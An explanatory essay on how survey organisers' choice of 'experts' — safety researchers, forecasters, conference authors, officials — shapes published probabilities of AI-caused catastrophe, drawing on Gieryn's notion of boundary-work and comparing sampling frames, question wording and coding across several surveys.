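# Who counts as an expert on AI risk, and how the choice changes the estimate

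## What boundary-work is and why it bears on estimates of AI risk

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. No such event has ever happened, so nobody can calculate its frequency from past cases, as an insurer does for house fires. The published figures come from asking people who are presumed to have relevant expertise. Their probability estimates, informally called p(doom), range from a tiny fraction of 1% to 95%. This spread is partly due to disagreement about the technology and partly due to the choice of whom to ask.

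In February 2026, 59 leaders of the AI safety field gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. A month later, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that only about 3% of the more than 4,000 AI researchers surveyed in 2024 named existential risk as their biggest worry. Both results can be true, because someone can put the chance of catastrophe at 25% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. But the surveys also sampled very different groups, each with some claim to be "the experts".

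Suppose five researchers in a university department estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 72%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean, which is the sum divided by the number of people, is 20% because one very high answer pulls it up. Now suppose the surveyor had instead used the attendance list of a workshop on AI disasters, and only the three most worried researchers had attended. The median would be 20% and the mean about 32%, though nobody had changed their mind. The difference comes from the sampling frame, which is the list of people from which a survey invites its respondents.

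Most countries keep a register of doctors that a survey can sample from, but no such register exists for AI. O'Donovan and colleagues therefore built their own list of AI researchers from people who had written papers in four AI categories of an online archive. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, instead required at least two years of work on AI risk or at least three substantive publications. A computer-vision specialist who has never thought about risk would qualify only under the first rule, while a lawyer with three years' work on AI liability may well qualify only under the second. Both rules are reasonable, but the choice between them partly determines the survey's result.

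### Gieryn's account of how scientists draw the line

Sociologists call it boundary-work when people try to draw a line around science or expertise so that some gain authority and others lose it. The standard account is by Thomas Gieryn, a sociologist at Indiana University. His *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983) begins with philosophers' failure to settle what separates science from everything else. Karl Popper had proposed that a scientific theory must be refutable by evidence. The sociologist Robert Merton had pointed to scientific norms such as disinterestedness and organised scepticism. Critics kept finding the proposed traits in activities that nobody calls science, or failing to find them in working laboratories.

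Gieryn noticed that people separated science from non-science every day without waiting for philosophers to define the difference. Schools taught chemistry and left out alchemy. The US National Science Foundation funded some physicists but no psychics. Scientists' careers and funding depended on such decisions, which made demarcation a practical problem for them, and Gieryn studied how they handle it in public. He found that they attribute *selected* characteristics to science. Science has many features, some of which conflict, and speakers choose the ones that distinguish it from whichever rival they face at the time.

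His clearest case is John Tyndall, who followed Michael Faraday at the Royal Institution in London and wanted public money for science when posts and laboratories were scarce. One obstacle was the Church. Victorian governments asked it for national days of prayer against cattle plague and cholera, and when the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid in the early 1870s, clergymen credited the prayers. Tyndall encouraged an experiment, never carried out, in which the nation would pray for a single hospital and someone would compare its death rates before and after. When arguing against the clergy, he described science as useful, empirical, sceptical of authority and free of emotion.

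Tyndall's other obstacle was the engineers. They had produced steam engines and telegraphs, and much of the public believed they had done it without help from scientists. Tyndall couldn't set science apart by its usefulness or respect for fact, since engineers could claim both, so he described it as theoretical. Brewers, he said, had learned from long experience "the conditions, not the reasons, of success", and only science could supply the reasons. He also presented science as worth having for its own sake, like Homer's *Iliad*. Gieryn suggests a practical motive for this last argument. If science were merely profitable, Prime Minister Gladstone could reply, as he often did, that industrialists should pay for it themselves.

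Tyndall was fighting outsiders, but in Edinburgh in the early 1800s the dispute was among people who all claimed to be scientists. Phrenologists held that the bumps on a skull reveal a person's character, and the public regarded their leading advocate, George Combe, as a legitimate scientist until at least 1820. The city's anatomists wanted to exclude phrenologists from science. They and their allies argued that phrenology was a religious and political project, and that its claims were too vague to be disproved. The philosopher William Hamilton did test one claim. Combe believed that the cerebellum governs sexual activity and is larger in men, but Hamilton found it larger in women. Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one.

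They also disagreed about who was fit to judge. Hamilton challenged Combe to produce one practising anatomist who would stake a reputation on phrenology. Combe replied that the experts could not judge fairly, because most of them had already declared their contempt for phrenology, and he told his audiences to look at nature for themselves. Both arguments have close parallels in the debate over AI risk. Combe lost the dispute. Edinburgh University refused him its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. Physiological psychologists later adopted some phrenological ideas but did not accept the phrenologists into their field.

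Gieryn's last case came from the year before he published. Officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet military was profiting from open American research, and in August 1982 the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optical engineering meeting in San Diego. In response, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences issued a report concluding that university research needed no restrictions. The panel distinguished basic research in universities from the technology that others make from it, and blamed the leaks mainly on equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade. Elsewhere in the report, where the scientists wanted money, they played down that distinction, telling legislators that American technological leadership rests on science and remarking that federal funding for universities had levelled off.

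Gieryn draws one use of boundary-work from each case. Tyndall was expanding his profession's authority into territory that others held. The anatomists were expelling rivals, which is usually done with labels such as "pseudo" and "amateur". The Academy's panel was protecting scientists' autonomy by placing the blame for bad consequences outside the profession. Gieryn adds that scientists no doubt also use boundary-work in disputes between specialties. This use matters most for AI, where many of the people on each side have respectable credentials.

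### What a strategic line does not prove

Gieryn does not dismiss a definition of expertise just because someone gains from it. Tyndall, the anatomists and the Academy's panel chose among true descriptions of science. Gieryn writes that nobody can accuse them of "bad faith", because science really is both pure and applied, both theoretical and empirical.

The Edinburgh case shows, more strongly than Gieryn himself argues, that people who draw a line out of self-interest can still be right. The anatomists had posts and reputations to protect, and they drew the line where it suited them, but they were right that the bumps on a skull do not reveal character. An AI safety researcher may say that only people who have studied catastrophic risk should estimate it, and a sceptic may say that only people who build the systems should. Pointing out that the speaker benefits does not settle whether the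 speaker is right. One still has to ask whether the people inside the line know more about the question than the people outside it. Boundary-work offers no test for that, though rival theories of expertise do. In a later book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science* (1998), Gieryn found no stable criteria that absolutely distinguish science from non-science, but that does not mean every line is equally good.

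### The people who might count

The largest group is machine-learning authors, which includes anyone who has published a paper on any subject in the main AI venues or archives. There are well over a hundred thousand of them. They know how at least some part of the systems works, but many have never studied the arguments about catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. This could be because not knowing the arguments makes people complacent, but it could equally be because people who find the arguments weak stop reading them.

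AI safety researchers are people who work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI and describe their work that way. The definition includes self-description because people dispute the field's boundaries. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose counting any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They show that many people in the field talk as if "AI safety" referred only to catastrophic risks from future systems. They say the definition matters because a discipline's boundaries affect who is regarded as an expert and who gets a place in public and political discussion. Their wider definition would presumably also lower the field's median p(doom), because it would include people who entered the field with other concerns.

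Much of the work that Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to admit is now called AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, use the term "boundary work" for what happens between the AI ethics and AI safety communities, including disputes over who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics. They had to draw a boundary themselves when they chose which papers to compare. For ethics, they could use the field's two main conferences. Safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they extended an earlier collection with papers from a list of 35 laboratories and from individual authors. They acknowledge that this choice may have biased the result.

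Company staff are harder to classify. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed the warning and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took Hubinger's post for either a communications blunder or fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. Hubinger is also a safety researcher, and the groups overlap a good deal. The same job gives a person a close view of the newest systems and a financial interest in how the public sees them, so it can be a reason to listen to that person or to discount what they say. Surveys that recruit elsewhere may include few such people. Of the 227 participants in *Prioritization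 of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* who gave their type of employer, nine worked at a frontier AI company.

Forecasters claim a different kind of authority, based on their record of prediction. Superforecasters are people who have made unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, usually without special knowledge of AI. Whether they are less worried than the specialists depends on the question. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a mid-2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, included a question about harm far short of extinction: an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, and the median expert gave it 62%.

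Social scientists who study AI often write about which of the other groups deserves a hearing. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper from August 2026, places AI safety in a "space between fields", where people with mixed credentials connect universities to companies. O’Donovan and colleagues, who work in a department of science and technology studies, recommend scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology while holding a political or financial stake in it. They want policymakers to turn from speculative future risks to the social and technical ones that already worry the public. If policymakers agreed, people with their training would gain standing. Their advice is therefore boundary-work too, though, as with the anatomists, it may still be good.

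### Why governments need an answer

Who counts as an expert matters to officials as well as sociologists. Haas (1992) argued in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* that governments facing technical uncertainty turn to specialists, who may then shape how a state understands its own interests. Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge within it. Its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for valid knowledge and a policy project. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who saw such a community forming in AI safety. They credited its influence partly to close-knit networks and shared jargon, and warned of intellectual monoculture.

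AI presents the uncertainty that Haas described. When a United Nations (UN) scientific panel on AI released its preliminary report in July 2026, its members warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). If governments have to act before the evidence is clear, their decisions will depend heavily on whose judgement they use.

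The panel is an official answer to who the experts are. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and the UN chose 40, weighing expertise in AI and related fields along with interdisciplinary perspective and balance of gender and geography. The list included a senior director at Google DeepMind and a principal research scientist at Microsoft, CTV News reported. When the General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote, and UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* notes an objection that the UN was overreaching its mandate by creating such a panel. Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN, said in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, that governments need assessments that take account of politics, but scientists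 need to be free of political influence to produce credible ones. Geographical balance is a political criterion in this sense, and it changes who gets in. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which selected experts only by experience and publications, 79% of those who gave a region came from North America or Europe.

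## Estimates from people chosen by invitation: safety researchers and forecasting panels

The UN chose its scientific panel from people who had applied. Groups that supply probabilities of AI catastrophe are usually assembled less formally, by an organiser who chooses whom to invite. That choice limits the range of answers before anyone writes a question. If the organiser invites only people who work full time on preventing a catastrophe, hardly any of them will put the chance at one in a million, because few people would devote their career to a risk they thought that small.

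The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risk. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and many AI safety researchers have ties to it. The 25% median for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, mentioned earlier, comes from a survey of attendees at the 2026 summit, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published. Their mean was 34%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. Nine people said 70% or more, and the highest answer was 95%.

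No Summit respondent answered below 5%, although some people who have spent months on the question give lower estimates. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that mixed specialists with superforecasters, about one participant in twenty put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at one in a million or less, not counting seven who answered zero. Extinction is a narrower outcome than the one in the Summit question, but that can hardly explain why the lowest answers differ by a factor of tens of thousands, and the Summit's respondents included nobody with such views.

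The question behind the 25% figure did not mention AI, so the figure is not a p(doom). One respondent was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put the chance of extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

### Why doubters rarely lead the field

Critics commenting on the published results objected that people who find the arguments for AI catastrophe weak usually work on something else, so a meeting of the field's leaders will include few doubters. The organisers had themselves warned that their respondents had probably already concluded that these risks deserve dedicated work.

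One critic thought the same filter applied, less strongly, to beliefs about how soon advanced AI will arrive. A person who expects it in a hundred years has little reason to make AI safety a career today. The median Summit attendee gave a 50% chance that AI able to automate more than 90% of jobs would arrive by 2033. Attendees who gave earlier dates tended to give higher estimates of the risk, though the correlation was weak (−0.25).

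The usual reply is that these people have thought about the question more than anybody else, and that nobody discounts cardiologists' opinions on heart disease just because they chose cardiology. But cardiologists see their patients recover or die, which corrects their judgement over time, while people who work on AI extinction have never seen a case. Nobody doubted that heart disease existed before cardiologists took it up, either.

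A made-up example shows how the reply can be true and the estimate still be misleading. Suppose 1,000 people study the arguments with equal care, and 200 conclude that the risk is 25% and 800 that it is 1%. One in ten of the worried people then takes a job in AI safety, and so does one in 200 of the others, perhaps because they like the technical problems. The field now has 20 worried members and four unworried ones, so its median estimate is 25%, while the median among all 1,000 people is 1%. The 796 unworried people who went elsewhere thought about the risk as carefully as the people who joined the field.

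The reply works only if study itself raises people's estimates, so that doubters would change their minds if they studied the question for as long. Forecasting researchers have partly tested this.

A critic who works on AI safety also said that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing one cluster of views, given them memos by prominent members of that cluster, polled them, and then presented the results as what the field's leaders think. This amounts to accusing the organisers of manufacturing consensus, which means creating apparent agreement through the choice of respondents or questions rather than through shared evidence. The critic was mainly concerned with the answers about priorities. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more effort on the danger that a few people use AI to seize power, as several widely read memos had recommended.

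The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' own votes had decided which memos became prominent. They also thought the answers showed a wide range of opinion. Another safety researcher listed five schools of thought about existential risk that the critic's cluster leaves out, among them academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI development. An attendee estimated that two or three of the five had decent representation at the Summit. A reader who wants to hear only from AI safety researchers therefore still has to decide which ones to include.

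### Two lists of the same field

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger sent a two-question survey to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI. He asked how likely it was that the future would turn out drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answers were 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about ten points higher.

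At about the same time, another team surveyed the field and received 75 replies. The median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe due to AI was 10% and the mean was 23%. Both were much lower than Bensinger's, even though the question covered AI catastrophe from any cause, including deliberate misuse, which should have made the estimates higher.

Bensinger wrote to MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and a few other organisations. The other team left out OpenAI and DeepMind and added a number of smaller research centres, along with independent researchers whom these groups recommended. They also wanted people who had taken time to form their own view of the risk, while Bensinger wanted anyone who researched long-term AI topics. MIRI staff made up five of the 27 people who gave Bensinger an employer, but one of 43 in the other survey. This difference could matter a good deal, because MIRI staff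 gave a median of 70% on Bensinger's second question and OpenAI staff gave 26%.

However, MIRI was not the main reason for the gap. Without its staff and the people who gave no employer, Bensinger's median on that question was still 26%. The answer format may have contributed. The other team offered a menu of probabilities with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which might have made low answers seem normal. Bensinger let people write in any number, but thought that knowing his views might have swayed some of them.

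Bensinger also warned of non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. Nearly two-thirds of the people on the list had not replied. Colleagues' views were hard to guess even for someone working in the field. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the first risk above 10%. Of the 19 who replied from those organisations, 11 (58%) did.

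### A panel built from several professions

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to build a panel that does not depend on one community. Earlier surveys, such as the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), mostly invited authors from AI conferences. Since June 2025 the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions to the same people roughly every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they wanted the prominent experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult. Defining expertise this way favours people who are already well known.

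The researchers drew up four lists of people to invite. The first had computer scientists, chosen by citations and by highly rated conference papers. The second had economists, including some who had written much-cited work on AI and technology. For the third, on industry, they looked for contributors to leading AI models and employees of well-funded AI companies. For the fourth, on policy, they approached research staff at institutions that lead the debate. They also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and let invitees recommend others.

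The four lists had about 4,000 names, and 280 of those people completed at least one survey. About 11% of the people on the policy list completed one, compared with under 4% on the industry list. People who joined by other routes brought the number of experts on the panel to 339. The panel also included 60 superforecasters, recruited through a company that keeps a register of them, and 1,400 members of the public, most of whom had been active in the institute's earlier studies.

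Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, superforecasters $1,000, and members of the public $8 a survey. Prizes for accurate forecasts give people a reason to say what they really believe about questions that will be answered in the next few years, but nobody on the panel can expect to collect a prize for a forecast about 2100.

Murphy and colleagues compared the people invited with those who responded. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. The researchers counted anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk as having such ties, so these figures roughly measure how much the safety field was over-represented. Staff of the top AI laboratories were under-represented, making up 18% of invitees and 8% of respondents.

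To correct for this, the researchers used a standard polling method called raking. If a group makes up 28% of respondents but should make up 14%, each of its members counts as half a person, and everyone else counts as about 1.2. The researchers then did the same for age, experience, gender and other traits, and repeated the adjustments until the weighted panel resembled the list of invitees on every trait. Murphy and colleagues found that the weighting hardly changed their results.

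That is reassuring, but less so for forecasts of catastrophe. Murphy and colleagues reported on the first three surveys, which covered AI progress, scientific discovery and the adoption of AI. A person's ties to the safety field may affect their forecast of mass death much more than their forecast of how many working hours will involve AI. Raking also assumes that people who replied think like people with the same traits who did not. If the most worried economists were the most likely to accept the invitation, changing the weight given to economists would not reveal it.

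In the panel's ninth survey, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an event, caused directly by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts' median probability of such an event was 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for the same probability under two assumptions about how far AI gets by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. In written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less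 time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a catastrophe occurred.

This fivefold difference matters when organisers choose experts. A panel of experts who all expect rapid progress would report several times the risk reported by a panel of experts who expect slow progress, even if the two panels agreed exactly on how dangerous each kind of world would be. The Summit's attendees were closer to the first kind of panel, with a median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) of 2033, compared with 2050 for the LEAP experts. LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work but is stricter in some other ways.

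Even the 10% is well below the Summit's 25%, partly because a permanent loss of human control in which few people died would count in the Summit question but not in LEAP's.

The same institute has also begun to collect forecasts from a panel of AI models. It chooses the four models that score highest on an index of capabilities, with at most one from each model family. In September 2026 their median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12.3%, more than twice the human experts' figure. Their individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so dropping one or two models could change the result noticeably.

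### What months of argument changed

The 2022 tournament mentioned above, the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, was an earlier project of the same institute. It brought together superforecasters and specialists in subjects relevant to existential risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. From June to October, they forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and tried to change one another's minds.

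The domain experts' and superforecasters' views barely converged over the months of argument. The experts' median probability that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 was 12%, and the superforecasters' was about 2%. For catastrophe from all causes, the experts gave 20% and the superforecasters 9%, a proportionally smaller gap.

Selection may explain part of the gap. Of the experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts whose forecasts counted at the end were therefore unusually willing to spend months on a question that many of their colleagues would find too speculative.

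The LEAP figures are a reason to take this seriously. Both projects defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and both used the same end date. Experts in the 2022 tournament put the probability at 12%, while those on the 2026 panel put it at 5%. AI advanced enormously between the two surveys, so one would expect the estimates to rise. The simplest explanation for the drop is that the institute invited different kinds of experts. It looked for people who knew about existential risk in 2022 and people whom a minister or an official might consult in 2026.

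In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on 22 people chosen because they disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and the other eleven were concerned about the risk. The concerned group's median estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, and neither group changed its estimate substantially.

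This is the closest thing to a test of the claim that people who doubt the risk have not thought about it enough. The sceptics hardly moved towards the concerned group, so study by itself does not seem to raise estimates. The concerned group did not lower its estimates either, which counts just as much against the idea that worried people have never met a good objection. Both results are limited because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, who are probably the hardest to persuade. Two months is also short compared with the years that some safety researchers have given to the subject.

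Superforecasters have become less sceptical about AI in general since then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a LEAP survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a question from nine months earlier about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale up to 10. Among people who answered both times, experts' ratings rose by 0.20 points and superforecasters' by 0.39. The superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2047, three years before the experts'. Their 2% estimate from 2022 may therefore not reflect what they would say today.

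### People from outside both communities

Officials and soldiers might offer a check on these estimates, since most of them have built their careers on other dangers. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 current and former US officials, military officers and specialists between April and July 2026. In its *AI and the Future of National Security*, 40% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million or more people by 2050. This death threshold is much lower than LEAP's, which would require more than 800 million deaths at today's population.

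However, about 93% of these respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some form, so they were not quite outsiders. The institute also ran the project with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Generals who thought the subject was hype might well have ignored the invitation.

The table sets out whom each organiser chose and what they asked.

| Population | Method of selection | Outcome asked about | Date | Result |
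|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit on Existential Security attendees (59) | Invitation to leaders of work on existential risk; only those who agreed to publication | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | February 2026 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| AI safety researchers, Bensinger's survey (44) | About 117 people, mostly at a few chosen organisations | Future drastically worse because AI systems do not do what their deployers wanted | May 2021 | Median 30%, mean about 40% |
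| AI risk researchers, second survey (75) | Wider list with more small research centres | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 2021 | Median 10%, mean 23% |
| LEAP experts | Lists of prominent people in four professions, plus recommendations; paid and reweighted | AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | May–June 2026 | Median 5%; 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
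| Persuasion Tournament, domain experts | Specialists in existential risks who stayed to the end | Same threshold and end date as LEAP | June–October 2022 | Median 12% |
| Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters | Record of accurate short-term forecasts | Same threshold and end date as LEAP | June–October 2022 | Median about 2% |
| Adversarial collaboration (22) | Picked for strong disagreement | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | April–May 2023 | Medians 20% (concerned) and 0.12% (sceptics) |
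| US national security practitioners (111) | Targeted for government or technical experience | AI catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050 | April–July 2026 | 40% gave a chance of 5% or more |

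## Estimates from everyone who publishes on machine learning

Survey organisers can avoid choosing experts one by one by writing to everyone who has published a paper on machine learning. Outsiders can check this rule, and it gives a specialist in robot vision the same standing as the head of a safety institute. Two teams used it on a large scale within a year of each other, and their results seem to conflict. One survey led to headlines about researchers who see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the other team, answered the title question with "Our survey suggests not".

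### Four questions about extinction

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs ESPAI, the survey of conference authors mentioned earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the October 2023 round. The researchers collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 of the addresses did not work. Of the people with working addresses, 2,778 replied, or 15%. The 2016 and 2022 rounds had covered only two of the conferences.

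The team wanted replies from people with no special interest in the subject. In a pilot, they offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The paid group replied at a much higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50 for a questionnaire that took about 15 minutes. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress".

Each respondent then received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Some estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Others estimated the probability of this happening within 100 years. The rest estimated the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI will cause the same outcome. The median was 5% for the first two questions and 10% for the question about loss of control. The means were higher, between 14%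 and 19%, because a minority gave very high answers.

The 10% median for extinction through loss of control is odd because it is higher than the median for extinction from AI in general. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be the more likely of the two. Each person saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. But the versions were assigned at random, and the 2022 survey produced the same two medians, so the wording is the most likely cause of the gap. Naming a mechanism may make the outcome easier to picture, and people may then give it a higher probability.

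A fourth question, which went to everyone, asked respondents to assume that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%, and the mean was 9%. About 68% of respondents thought a good outcome was more likely than a bad one, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

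It is unclear how reliable a figure like 5% is. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. The respondents' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but put the same chance of machines being able to take over every occupation almost 70 years later, at 2116, though the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell by a factor of nearly a million when the question came with examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning.

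Some critics suspect that people who write 5% mean something tiny. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that somebody who believes in a one-in-a-million risk and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1. Many respondents also wrote 10% or more, and it would be strange if all of them had meant a tiny risk too. Grace's argument is a good answer to these critics, but it does not show that respondents could tell 5% from 2%.

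Grace concedes that the headlines went too far in one respect. The questions covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and some respondents commented that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind, so nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to extinction.

### A survey that asked for worries instead

O'Donovan and colleagues, the University College London team whose 3% figure appeared at the start, think that asking AI researchers for such probabilities is a mistake. They believe it treats researchers as people with privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. O'Donovan's team wanted to ask researchers about their own field and compare the answers with the public's.

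When the London team's first results came out, Tech Brew (2025) quoted their complaint that a few powerful people, some of them "self-proclaimed 'experts'", drown out the range of views among researchers. To reach ordinary researchers, the team listed 165,226 authors from the online archive and wrote to 99,516 of them, picked at random. Anyone can post in the archive without passing peer review, so the list includes more company staff than a list of journal authors would, along with scientists who apply AI to other subjects and social scientists who study it.

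| | ESPAI | University College London |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling frame | Authors published in 2022 at five conferences or in one journal | Authors of papers in four categories of an online archive, January 2020 to February 2024 |
| Date | October 2023 | June–July 2024 |
| Invited | 20,066, of whom 18,459 had working addresses | 99,516 |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Began to answer | 2,778 (15%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
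| Reached the end | About 14% | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Replies analysed | Varies by question, since most went to a random subset | 4,260 (4.3%) |
| What the team asked | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
| Result | Median 5%, or 10% in the loss-of-control version | 3.4% of answers concerned existential risk |

Among the London team's respondents, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks greater, compared with 28% of the public in a British government survey. Asked for their single greatest worry, 3,718 respondents wrote an answer. The most common was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

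The 5% is a probability and the 3.4% is a share of people, so both can be true. In ESPAI, Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern various AI scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion at 79%. If the survey had let each person choose only one concern, few might have chosen extinction, but the median probability would still have been 5%.

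If 5% is read literally as the chance that everyone dies, it amounts to more than 400 million deaths on average, and hardly anyone expects misinformation to do harm on that scale. An author who took the number at face value would presumably name extinction as the greatest worry. Perhaps many authors don't, which would fit their sensitivity to wording. Or perhaps people worry about what they see every day, whatever probability they would give for a remote disaster. Neither team asked the same people for both a probability and their greatest worry, so nobody can tell from these surveys which explanation is right.

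Other answers to ESPAI are just as hard to place on one side of the debate. Of those asked about research on AI safety, 70% wanted society to give it more priority. But of those asked about other people's concerns over future AI risks, 55% thought the concerns were due to a large extent or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

### How the coders drew their line

An open question lets people answer in their own words, but someone has to decide what each answer is about. The London researchers tried software first and found it unhelpful. One of them then sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories, or codes. After discussion, the team settled on 51 codes for the whole set and allowed up to three for each answer. The percentages add up to about 137, so a fair number of answers must have received more than one code. Karanam, who did most of the coding, writes that subjective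 judgement shaped the categories.

The code "existential risk" covers about 126 answers, and its published example is "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction". The team used separate codes for "alignment and control" (4.0%), the worry that AI will not follow human values or stay under human control, and for "disempowerment" (1.0%), whose example begins "Eventual disempowerment of humans". In ESPAI, a single question covered both extinction and severe and permanent disempowerment, so the same fear could count as existential risk there but fall under a different code in this survey.

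Together, the three codes cover between 4.0% of all answers, if they overlapped completely, and 8.4%, if no answer had more than one of them. At 8.4%, the combined worry would rank fourth, just behind misinformation, while existential risk alone ranks sixteenth. Two other codes covered "advanced AI" (2.0%), meaning superintelligent or sentient systems, and unspecified fears about "safety" (1.6%), one of which was that AGI is coming before anyone is ready. Adding these could bring the total to 12%.

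O'Donovan and colleagues did combine codes to report that nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, and they conclude that researchers worry mainly about what people do with AI once it leaves the laboratory. They could have reported a combined figure for loss of control in the same way. Both ways of grouping the answers are accurate, but they lead to different headlines. Still, no grouping of the loss-of-control codes comes close to a majority, so the finding that most authors named something else doesn't depend on the choice of codes.

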